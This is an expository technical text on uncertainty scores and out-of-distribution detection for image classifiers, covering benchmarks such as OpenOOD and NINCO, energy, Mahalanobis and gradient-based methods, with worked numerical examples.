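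### Can the two parts separate ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones?

Researchers often treat mean entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the image itself, and disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. If snow covers half of a sign, it may be impossible to tell which of two signs it is, and more training images won't help. They probably will help if the model is uncertain because the sign has a rare design. An operator who could distinguish these cases could ask for another photograph in the first and collect training data in the second.

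Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether the split works in practice on ImageNet, using twelve methods built on the ResNet-50 network, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. For every method, the two parts ranked images in a similar order, with a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 (1 means the order is identical). If the parts measured different things, many images would score high on one and low on the other. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

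Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also relatively rare in ImageNet, so models learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues used a related way of splitting uncertainty and estimated that this effect produces a correlation of at most 0.45. That leaves much of the observed correlation unexplained.

The arithmetic of splitting uncertainty into mean entropy and disagreement may partly explain why the two rise together. Suppose two members' logits for the first class are half a unit above and half a unit below a central value. If the central value is 0, their probabilities for that class are 0.62 and 0.38, the mean entropy is 0.66 nats and the disagreement is 0.030. If it is 4, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.97, the mean entropy is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.002. The same difference in logits thus produces about fourteen times as much disagreement when the members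 are undecided, and the mean entropy is also higher.

Disagreement can also fail to identify unfamiliar images. If every member of an ensemble labels the deer sign "hump" with a confidence of 0.99, the disagreement is 0.

A more promising approach is to use two unrelated scores. Mucsányi and colleagues paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with the Mahalanobis score (explained in the next section), which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score was also unrelated to how much people disagreed about an image's label, which the researchers used as a proxy for true ambiguity. The other methods correlated only modestly with this disagreement, at roughly 0.37 to 0.46.

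A low correlation between two scores doesn't alone show that one measures aleatoric uncertainty and the other epistemic. Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, report a correlation of 0.048 between their two scores over 21,324 detections in an object-tracking task, but they chose the weights in the epistemic score partly to reduce this correlation. Their *aleatoric* score is a version of the Mahalanobis distance, reasoning that blur and occlusion move an image away from where most features lie. Mucsányi and colleagues treat the Mahalanobis score as epistemic. Distance from the training images can't distinguish a damaged image from one that is merely unfamiliar, since both can have unusual features.

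Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested uncertainty estimates in a different way, by using them to choose which examples people should label next. Total uncertainty consistently did better than epistemic uncertainty on two tabular datasets and at least as well on CIFAR-10, even though epistemic uncertainty should be ideal for this task because it is the part that new labels can reduce. They suggest that this may reflect poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than a flaw in the idea. Until better estimates exist, an operator has little basis for using this split to decide whether to collect training data or ask for another photograph.

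### Finding errors before and after a shift

Elaborate methods are little better than an ordinary network's confidence at the simpler task of finding wrong predictions. Mucsányi and colleagues compared 18 methods on ImageNet, and most had an AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions within 0.014 of an ordinary network's. Evidential methods, which train a network to output a distribution over class probabilities, did considerably better, but they also made the classifier less accurate. Their advantage disappeared when the classifiers being compared had similar accuracy.

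AUROC alone is a poor basis for judging a method, because a model can be better at detecting its mistakes and still make so many more of them that the user is worse off. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) recommends the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective error averaged over all levels of coverage. The AURC is 0.22 for the ten predictions in the first section. A perfect ranking, with the four errors last, would lower it to 0.11. A more accurate model would also lower it.

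That work introduced FD-Shifts, a benchmark that brought together four research fields that had evaluated their methods differently: detecting misclassified images, detecting out-of-distribution images, estimating predictive uncertainty, and selective classification, in which a model may withhold a prediction. It was the first to compare leading scores from all four fields across a range of distribution shifts. Such a comparison was needed because operators want to catch wrong labels whatever their cause, and a score that is very good at detecting new classes may be poor at detecting ordinary misclassifications. In their review of this kind of evaluation, Kalita and Singh conclude that elaborate alternatives rarely beat the simple scores at detecting failures.

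Hofman and colleagues found a similar result with a different set of methods. When the model could decline to answer on ImageNet, a single ResNet-50 was highly competitive. Deep ensembles had a clearer advantage on images very unlike ImageNet, such as close-ups of textures. The extra computation an ensemble needs is therefore easier to justify when unfamiliar images are the main concern.

The scores are most needed after a distribution shift, but early results were discouraging. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019), a large comparison of methods under shift, found that both accuracy and calibration deteriorate, according to Minderer and colleagues.

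Later results depend strongly on the dataset. When Mucsányi and colleagues tested their methods on ImageNet-C, accuracy fell below 25% at the highest severity, but the AUROC for finding errors stayed almost constant. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC fell along with the accuracy. They suggest that the variety of ImageNet's training images may explain the difference. Kalita and Singh also found a drop for 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with the AUROC of confidence falling from 0.920 on clean images to 0.835 on corrupted ones.

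The error rate among accepted predictions (the selective error) can rise after a distribution shift even if AUROC stays constant, because the model makes more errors overall. Suppose a confidence threshold accepts 80% of a model's right predictions and 20% of its wrong ones, both before and after the shift. If the model classifies 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly, the system accepts 640 right predictions and 40 wrong ones, a selective error of 6%. If the model classifies only 250 of 1,000 shifted images correctly, the system accepts 200 right predictions and 150 wrong ones, a selective error of 43%.

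Mucsányi and colleagues compared methods for estimating uncertainty and conclude that the best scores for predictive uncertainty are ready for deployment. They see support in a 2023 study by Galil and colleagues, who compared 523 ImageNet classifiers. The conclusion is reasonable for natural photographs like those in ImageNet, but the CIFAR-10 results show that it does not extend to every classifier. It is also doubtful in medicine, where Kalita and Singh cite a benchmark of images under distribution shift in which no single score was best across settings. Good results from ordinary ImageNet classifiers are also weak evidence about models like CLIP, given the estimator failures under shift mentioned in the previous section.

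### When stability under small changes adds information

Another approach is to alter the image slightly and check whether the label changes. A label that changes when the image is rotated by two degrees seems less trustworthy. Kalita and Singh tested this with six mild changes: a small rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, light blur and JPEG compression. Label stability is the share of these changes that leave the label the same. Their consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the mean change in confidence. If the label stays the same under five of the six changes and the confidence moves by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.94)/2, or about 0.89.

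On clean images, this score was worse at finding errors than plain confidence, with an average AUROC of 0.819 against 0.876 for the 16 classifiers described earlier. It also needs seven runs of the network per image, which made prediction 8 to 15 times slower. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, label stability did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.508.

An inequality helps to explain this. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the two largest logits and $\Delta$ the vector of changes in the logits when the image is altered. The label can change only if

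$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$$

For the stop sign with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the gap between "stop" and "yield" is 2. The smallest movement that makes the two logits equal lowers "stop" by 1 and raises "yield" by 1. Its length is $\sqrt{2}$, which is the gap divided by $\sqrt{2}$.

Whether a label changes depends on the gap, which the operator already knows from the original image, and on how the logits move. Stability can therefore add information only if the logits move differently for wrong predictions than for right ones that started with the same logits. To check this, Kalita and Singh grouped images with similar gaps and tested whether the size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance.

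Stability did help where the confidences had become misleading. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, where average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 points, the consistency score beat the logit gap by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blur was the most useful single change, with an AUROC of 0.878 compared with 0.753 for the logit gap. Blurring removes part of the noise, so if the label changes, the noise probably caused the original label.

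An operator would find this advantage hard to use without knowing the shift beforehand. Kalita and Singh trained a simple model to combine the stability and confidence scores, then tested it on noisy images. Adding the stability score raised the AUROC by only 0.009 when the model was trained on clean images, and by 0.002 when it was trained on blur, weather and digital corruptions. The gain reached 0.067 only when the training set included labelled images with other types of noise.

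Adversarial attacks can also produce almost complete confidence in the wrong class. When an attack changed each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range, the consistency score separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, while confidence scored 0.37, which is worse than chance. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it by also making the altered image stable, but this added requirement cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 6% in a test that allowed changes of up to 4/255.

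Averaging the predictions on altered images can work better than counting how often they agree. For the 14 CIFAR-10 networks, Kalita and Singh averaged the probabilities over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image, which raised the AUROC of the confidence from 0.920 to 0.939. But averaging made no difference in another group of 13 models.

The inequality also leads to a guarantee that needs only one run of the network per new image. The operator first applies the six changes to a batch of unlabelled images and, for each image, records $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest movement of its logits. The operator then sets a threshold just above 95% of these values, and the system certifies any new image whose logit gap exceeds it. If the new images come from the same distribution as the batch, the probability that an image is certified but gets a different label under one of the six changes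 is at most 5%.

The guarantee held in all 84 test runs. On average, the system certified 23% of images, and 98.9% of those labels were right, compared with 82.6% of the rest. Coverage varied widely, and for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 the system certified only 1.2% of images. On corrupted versions it certified fewer than 1% in every case, so the guarantee is of little use after a shift.

A certified label can still be wrong, since stability concerns only whether the label would change. Kalita and Singh found many stable errors on retinal scans. One classifier kept its label under 91% of the changes, though only 63% of its labels were right. Scans showing drusen, deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images. The classifier recognised just 12% of them, and its wrong labels for these scans were as stable as its other labels.

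### Robustness quantification

The consistency score alters the image and keeps the model fixed. *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) instead varies the model and keeps the input fixed. Its robustness quantification measures how far the learned model could be from the truth before its label for a particular case would change. The resulting score measures how much uncertainty the prediction could withstand, whereas an uncertainty score tries to estimate how much there is.

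The method applies to classifiers that learn a probability $P(c, f)$ for every combination of a class $c$ and features $f$. One version mixes this distribution with an arbitrary other one, $Q$:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon\,Q$$

The robustness score is the largest share $\varepsilon$ for which no choice of $Q$ changes the label.

Suppose a model gives two cases the same probabilities, 90% for class A and 10% for class B, so their confidence and entropy are identical. The first case's features occur in 10% of all cases, so their joint probabilities with A and B are 0.09 and 0.01. The second case's features occur in only 0.1%, which gives 0.0009 and 0.0001. The most damaging $Q$ puts all its probability on class B with the case's exact features. It changes the label once $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ exceeds the difference between the two joint probabilities, which requires an $\varepsilon$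 of about 7.4% for the first case but only 0.08% for the second. A small error in the learned distribution could therefore reverse the second label, and neither confidence nor entropy would detect this.

An ordinary image classifier gives the probability of each class for an image but no probability for the image itself, so this calculation doesn't carry over directly. Detavernier and De Bock tested it on tables of medical, financial and other data, using naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent within each class. Neither entropy nor robustness was better on every dataset. They then ranked the cases by each score and took a weighted average of the two positions, choosing the weight on the training data. To compare the rankings, they averaged accuracy over all rejection rates. The combination raised this average from 0.860 with entropy alone to 0.884 on one version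 of a solar-flare dataset, but most improvements were much smaller. On a survey about healthy ageing, the combination did worse than either score alone.

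## Recognising images unlike the training data

The scores in the previous section measure how clearly a classifier's output favours one of its listed classes. The output can clearly favour one class even when the image belongs to none of them, as when the classifier labels the deer sign "hump" with a confidence of 0.99. Out-of-distribution detection tries to measure how much an image differs from the training data. In most benchmarks, an image counts as unfamiliar only if its class is absent from the training data.

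### One score and a threshold

A detector computes one score per image and flags the image if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The operator can set the threshold using only familiar images, by choosing the value that 95% of them pass. The detector will then wrongly flag about 5% of familiar images, as long as they keep resembling those used to set the threshold. The operator won't know what share of unfamiliar images the detector catches until some arrive.

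When unfamiliar images are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of those while flagging 5% of the familiar ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. If 10% of the images were unfamiliar, two thirds of its alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct when 1% of images are unfamiliar, the operator would have to cut false alarms to 0.9% of familiar images by setting a stricter threshold, which would also miss more unfamiliar images.

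Benchmarks don't reveal this problem because their usual measures don't depend on how common unfamiliar images are. These measures include AUROC and the miss rate, which here means the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

### Energy and distance

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and the energy score puts it back. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an image, in its simplest form, as

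$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

and flag images whose energy is high. The stop sign from the first section had logits of 4, 2 and 1, which give an energy of −4.17. The vaguer picture with logits of 1, −1 and −2 has an energy of −1.17. Both have a confidence of 0.844, so only the energy separates them. The two scores are related by $-E = z_{\max} - \ln p_{\max}$, which means that for a confident prediction the negative energy is almost the same as the largest logit.

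Liu and colleagues tested the energy score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with six sets of unfamiliar images. Using energy instead of confidence cut the average miss rate from 51% to 33%, but it raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919 and lowered the AUROC on two of the six sets. The training loss can't guarantee that familiar images end up with lower energy than unfamiliar ones, although Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar images. The loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which don't change if every logit rises by the same amount.

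Distance scores use the penultimate features $h$ instead of the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary around those averages. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

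$$d(x) = \min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar images vary little. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, an image 2 units from the class average along the first feature has a score of 4/4 = 1, while an image 2 units away along the second has a score of 4/0.25 = 16.

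This calculation assumes that each class forms a cloud of the same shape. The nearest-neighbour score in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) makes no assumption about shape. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from the new image to its $k$-th nearest training image:

$$r_k(x) = \left\| \frac{h}{\|h\|} - \tilde h_{(k)} \right\|$$

where $\tilde h_{(k)}$ is the scaled vector of that training image. With $k$ above 1, a single odd training image can't make a strange new image look familiar.

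The scores differ in what they need from the training data. The energy score needs none of it, so an operator who bought the classifier without the data can still use it. The Mahalanobis score needs labelled training images once, to compute the averages and the covariance. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the operator then stores about 6 million numbers. The nearest-neighbour score needs no labels, but the operator must keep the features of the training images, which is about 2.5 billion numbers for all 1.2 million ImageNet images. Storing these features is also a privacy risk if the training images are sensitive, such as medical scans.

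### Class names as a reference

Models such as CLIP turn images and texts into vectors in the same space, so a list of class names can replace the last layer of a classifier. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) computes the cosine similarity between an image and each class name, applies a softmax and uses the largest result as its score. This method needs no training images. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) explains that, for these models, "unfamiliar" now refers to any image outside the classes the user has named. Deer signs therefore count as unfamiliar if "deer" isn't on the list, even if CLIP's training data included thousands of them.

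Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, added a large number of negative labels, which name things outside the list. Write $a(x,t) = e^{\cos(x,t)/\tau}$ for the similarity of image $x$ and text $t$, where $\tau$ is a temperature. The score is the share of the total similarity that goes to the listed classes $t_c$ and not to the negative labels $\hat t_m$:

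$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c a(x,t_c)}{\sum_c a(x,t_c) + \sum_m a(x,\hat t_m)}$$

Suppose a picture of the deer sign has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with "hump warning" and 0.20 with each of the other thirteen signs. At a temperature of 0.01, the largest softmax value is 0.92, so the picture is treated as familiar. If the negative labels include "deer warning", with a similarity of 0.27, the score drops to 0.13. Without that label or a similar one, the score would stay high.

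### Near and far classes

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 detection methods under common rules, and its benchmark became the usual reference. For ImageNet, the familiar images are 45,000 photographs from its validation set. The far group of unfamiliar images contains plants, textures and varied web photographs. The near group contains SSB-hard, which has 980 classes from a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO, a smaller set that its makers checked by hand. Zhang and colleagues assigned the ImageNet test sets to these groups by detection difficulty, so the near group is harder by design. They also set aside unfamiliar images for tuning, because researchers in many earlier papers had tuned their methods on the test images.

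The table gives the AUROC of several scores for ResNet-50. Relative Mahalanobis, a variant of the Mahalanobis score, subtracts the distance to the training set as a whole from the distance to the nearest class. ASH, a variant of the energy score, sets the network's smaller internal values to zero before computing the energy.

| Score | Needed from the training data | Near classes | Far classes |
|---|---|---|---|
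| Confidence | nothing | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Largest logit | nothing | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy | nothing | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | class averages, covariance | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | the same, plus overall average and covariance | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbour | features of the training images | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | nothing | 0.782 | 0.957 |

On near classes, none of these scores is much better than plain confidence. The original Mahalanobis score is barely better than chance, which is surprising given Lee and colleagues' results. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, their full method caught 96.4% of the unfamiliar images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones, compared with 32.5% for confidence. That test was easier because house numbers look very different from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. Zhang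 and colleagues also list Lee and colleagues' 2018 paper among those that tuned on test images.

The ranking also depends on the network. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for Swin-T, which uses the newer transformer design. ASH, the best score in the table above, had an AUROC of 0.459 on SSB-hard and 0.471 on NINCO, both worse than chance. The paper's own score, based on a measure of how varied a set of images is, had an average miss rate of 39% over the five test sets, compared with 58% for confidence.

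The Mahalanobis score sometimes fails because it depends strongly on the length of the feature vector, so an unfamiliar image with a short feature vector can be mistaken for a familiar one. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) first scales all feature vectors to the same length, which makes such images detectable and brings the features closer to the Gaussian distributions the formula assumes.

### Familiar images in the test sets

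Many of the supposedly unfamiliar images in older test sets show objects from ImageNet's own classes. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each common test set. Leaving out unclear cases, they found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures. Some classes overlapped by name, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other images, the ImageNet object was in the background.

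Test images meant to be unfamiliar can also contain familiar objects, which can make a better model look worse. In one photograph of a flying fox, a strong classifier recognised the oranges, an ImageNet class, behind the animal, and the evaluation counted its high confidence as a mistake. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a successful detection. On the Species dataset, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector appeared to miss contained familiar objects.

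SSB-hard supplies half of OpenOOD's near group, so its contamination also affects the table above. If the contaminated 41.6% were indistinguishable from ordinary familiar images, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.79 on that set. The actual limit must be higher, since a recent classifier has reached 0.927. Many of the contaminated images probably still look unusual, for instance because the familiar object is small or partly hidden.

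Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, checking that each of its 5,879 images contained no ImageNet objects. They also made simple synthetic images of the kind a broken camera might produce. Surprisingly many detectors failed to flag these, including some that did well on natural photographs.

Newer classifiers do much better on the cleaned sets. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested EVA02-L, a large classifier with extensive pretraining, with 21 detectors. The best detector for each set had a miss rate of 16.9% on NINCO (AUROC 0.967) and 5.8% on OpenOOD's varied web photographs. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because an operator has to choose the detector before seeing the unfamiliar images. Image-text methods don't necessarily do better. The one in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.967 on Textures but only 0.842 on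 NINCO.

Rozumnyi and colleagues then made a harder test from ImageNet's mistakes. An earlier relabelling project had left 2,597 validation images without an ImageNet class. Annotators re-examined them and found 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Because these images come from the same collection as the familiar ones, a detector can't exploit differences in source or style. EVA02-L's best miss rate was 65.0%. At that rate, a detector in the base-rate example would catch 35 of the 100 unfamiliar images, and about 7% of its alarms would be correct. Few deployments will be this hard, since people had already mislabelled every one of the 655 images.

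On the same test, the miss rate with negative labels depended heavily on the choice of words. With labels from WordNet, a large English dictionary database, eight image-text models missed 74.6% on average. The selection procedure keeps words that are far from every class name, so it tends to leave out close relatives such as other fish. When a language model listed about 20 close relatives of each class instead, the average fell to 58.6%. With the true names of the unfamiliar objects as labels, it was 13.8%, so the models can tell most of these images apart, but only when given the right words.

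### An unfamiliar image is not always an error

Suppose a car photographs 1,000 road signs. The classifier mislabels 95 of the 950 that resemble its training data. Another 30 belong to classes it was trained on but have a foreign style, and it mislabels 6 of these. The last 20 belong to new classes, so all their labels are wrong. A perfect detector of images with an unfamiliar class or appearance would flag the last two groups, catching only 26 of the 121 errors and withholding 24 correct labels. The error rate among the remaining images would be 10%, only slightly below the original 12.1%.

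A score that is better at detecting new classes can be worse at finding wrong predictions. On OpenOOD's far classes, the largest logit has a higher AUROC than confidence, 0.896 against 0.852. When Kalita and Singh used the same two scores to find wrong predictions, confidence did better. The two comparisons used different networks and images, but the pattern makes sense because the overall level of the logits helps to detect a new class but not to choose between two known ones.

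A system should also respond differently to a new class than to a changed appearance. It should withhold its answer for the deer sign, but the classifier may well label a stop sign in fog correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested how detectors handle changed appearance by adding corrupted, stylised and re-collected photographs of listed classes to the familiar images. Detectors tended to flag these images as well, so the AUROC of most detectors on near classes fell by more than 10 points. The AUROC of confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608.

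They regard these false alarms as a fault, since a person would never call a blurred dog an unknown object. That is right if the aim is to find new classes. But the classifier labelled only 54% of the enlarged set of familiar images correctly, so many of the alarms would have prevented a wrong label. An operator who wants to avoid wrong labels should judge a detector by the selective error of the whole system, using a test that includes both new classes and altered images.

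### Do detectors measure the right thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, which is that a classifier learns whatever separates its own classes and does not need to learn what separates them from everything else. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network's features for cats and dogs overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score separated images of the training classes from dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

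Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector can do, to estimate how much information the features contain. Even with a very large pretrained network, the classifier's AUROC on one set of new classes was more than 5 points short of perfect. A non-linear classifier might separate more of the images, so they go too far in calling this shortfall irreducible. More convincingly, they found that restricting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others.

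Logit scores have a different weakness, because they reflect doubt about the label, which isn't the same as unfamiliarity. Familiar photographs that show objects from several classes produce high uncertainty, and the scores separated them from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The reverse failure occurred on the "striped" pictures in Textures, where the scores did no better than chance. This second example is weaker evidence because, as Bitterwolf and colleagues note, these pictures often show zebras, an ImageNet class.

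Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies:

- Training the network to be uncertain about a set of outside images improved detection of most new classes, but it cut accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance by over 10%.
- An extra "other" class worked only for images like its training examples. With cups and skyscrapers as the examples, a network that otherwise knew keyboards and porcupines recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters.
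- With enough familiar data, the disagreement within an ensemble vanishes, though unfamiliar images still exist.

Modelling the familiar images directly doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each image reduces to one number, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for familiar images and on 2 for unfamiliar ones. A perfect model of the familiar images gives −2 and 2 the same low probability, even though almost no unfamiliar images lie near −2. Flagging low-probability images therefore gives an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for flagging high numbers, but choosing the second rule requires knowing where the unfamiliar images lie.

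The objection explains why no detector can be good at everything, but detectors can still be useful. EVA02-L's AUROC of 0.967 on NINCO shows that features learned from broad data often separate new classes from known ones. Negative labels also add outside information that a classifier trained only on its own classes lacks. For an operator who mainly wants to avoid wrong labels, uncertainty about the label is a more relevant measure than how unfamiliar the image is.

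### Why detection needs assumptions

Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that detection of unfamiliar images is not learnable in general from familiar images alone. Suppose, for example, that familiar images reduce to numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If all unfamiliar images lie above 0.9, the best detector flags that range, with false alarms on 10% of familiar images. If they all lie below 0.1, the best detector flags that range instead. The training images are identical in both cases, so a learning method must produce the same rule for both. That rule either misses every unfamiliar image in one case or flags both ends and doubles the false alarms.

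A later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), gives exact conditions under which detection is learnable. For one family of problems, the method must be able to choose from every possible detector, except perhaps the one that flags everything. A network of fixed size can't represent all of these detectors.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that such results are too pessimistic about a technique that works reasonably well in practice. Part of the difficulty comes from requiring uniform learnability, which means that the same number of training examples must suffice for every problem in a family. If the number can vary between problems, several of the negative results become positive. This doesn't help with the example above, where additional familiar images would never reveal which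 end to flag.

The missing information has to come from knowledge of the setting. Countries publish catalogues of their road signs, which provide much of it, and an operator could use every sign outside the fourteen classes as a negative label. That would bring the detector closer to the 13.8% miss rate than to the 58.6%, if the image-text model can match the signs to their names. A dermatologist can list other skin diseases as negative labels, but no catalogue covers a smeared lens or a tattoo over the lesion.

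## Gradients computed at inference

Confidence, energy and distance scores come from a forward pass through the network, from pixels to logits. Another family of methods adds a backward pass, which developers normally use only in training. In training, the backward pass computes the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The optimizer then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

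Computing a gradient requires a label, but images in deployment don't come with one, so these methods assign one. For instance, a system could take a picture that the classifier has just labelled "stop", assign it the label "yield", and compute how the weights would have to change to fit that label. It records this change without applying it. The size or pattern of the change is meant to show whether the original label is trustworthy, or whether the picture resembles the training data.

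### The gradient of the last layer

Most of these methods look only at the weights of the last layer, where the gradient has a simple formula. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p_c$ for a label $c$. Writing out the softmax gives

$$J = -z_c + \ln \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of $J$ with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k - t_k$, where $t_k$ is 1 for the imposed label and 0 for every other class. Since $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, the derivative of the logit with respect to its weights is the feature vector $h$. The chain rule multiplies the two:

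$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_k} = (p_k - t_k)\,h$$

So every class gets a copy of the same penultimate features, multiplied by its probability minus its label.

Suppose the probabilities for stop, yield and no entry are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the features are (2, 1), and the imposed label is "yield".

| Class | Probability | Imposed label | Difference | Gradient for the class's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
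| Stop | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | (1.80, 0.90) |
| Yield | 0.08 | 1 | −0.92 | (−1.84, −0.92) |
| No entry | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | (0.04, 0.02) |

A training step moves against the gradient, so it would lower the logit for "stop", raise the one for "yield" by about as much, and hardly change the one for "no entry". The length of the whole gradient is the length of the feature vector times the length of the vector of differences, which is 2.24 × 1.29 ≈ 2.9. If the predicted label "stop" is imposed instead, the differences are −0.10, 0.08 and 0.02, and the gradient's length is only 0.29. A training step towards "yield", which contradicts this confident prediction, would therefore be about ten times as large as a step towards "stop".

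### One question for each class

*Introspective Learning* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) uses one such gradient for every class the classifier can predict. It treats each gradient as the answer to the question "why this class rather than that one?" If the classifier labels a bird as a spoonbill, the questions are why it isn't a flamingo, why it isn't a crane, and so on. The answers are vectors of numbers, although similar gradients can also produce heatmaps for people to look at. A second, smaller network takes these vectors as input and predicts the class again.

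With $N$ classes, this would take $N$ backward steps and produce $N$ tables like the one above. When the first network is confident, only the rows for the predicted and the imposed class have entries far from zero, so adding the tables together loses little information. A single backward step with a label of 1 for every class produces that sum directly. In the example, the differences for the three possible labels add up to (1.70, −0.76, −0.94), which is $3p_k - 1$ for class $k$.

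The published proof of the shortcuts approximates $e^z$ as $1 + z + z^2/2$, which is inaccurate at the large logits the proof also assumes. For a logit of 10, it gives 61 instead of about 22,000. But for cross-entropy the sum is exact without any approximation, because the loss is linear in the label. The assumption that the other rows are nearly empty is weaker, because a classifier is often unsure about noisy images, but it seems to do no harm in practice. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on noisy images was 71.57% with the shortcuts and 71.43% without them.

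The main experiments use a squared-error loss instead. The imposed label is $M$ for every class, where $M$ is the largest logit averaged over the training images. Up to a constant, the gradient for class $k$ is then $(z_k - M)\,h$. For the smaller networks, this gives 640 numbers (64 features times 10 classes), which the method rescales to between −1 and 1. The second network has three layers and is trained on the gradients of the original 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, with their true labels. The first network's weights stay fixed throughout.

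### The gains on noisy images

The main test used CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 corruptions at five severities to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, for a total of 950,000 images. For ResNet-18, the second network raised accuracy from 67.89% to 71.4%. The abstract reports this as a "4%" gain in robustness, though it is closer to 3.5 percentage points. Accuracy on clean images stayed almost the same, at 90.93% against 91.02%. The gain was above 5 points for seven of the corruptions and tended to grow with severity. Accuracy improved most on blurred images, and little or not at all on images with changed brightness, contrast or saturation.

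Prabhushankar and AlRegib compared nine ways of computing the loss on these same corrupted images and then used the best one. All nine beat the original network, but plain cross-entropy reached only 69.47%, a gain of 1.6 points. Some of the 3.5-point gain may therefore come from choosing the loss on the test set.

The second headline figure, 42%, is the average reduction in calibration error on the corrupted images. The four networks' errors fell from 0.14 to 0.07, 0.18 to 0.09, 0.13 to 0.06 and 0.16 to 0.10. These rounded values imply a cut of about 48%, so the abstract's figure is, if anything, too low. A more serious problem is that the original networks had no temperature scaling. Even with a temperature fitted on clean images, it might have closed part of the gap with very little extra computation.

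The method helps less when the first network is already robust. Adding distorted versions of some training images raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 67.89% to 76.86%, and the second network then added only 1.1 points. With AugMix, a stronger augmentation method, the second network raised accuracy only from 89.85% to 89.89%, although it still reduced calibration error by 43%. An operator who can retrain the classifier would gain more accuracy from augmentation, so the second network is mainly useful when retraining isn't possible, though it still requires the original training images.

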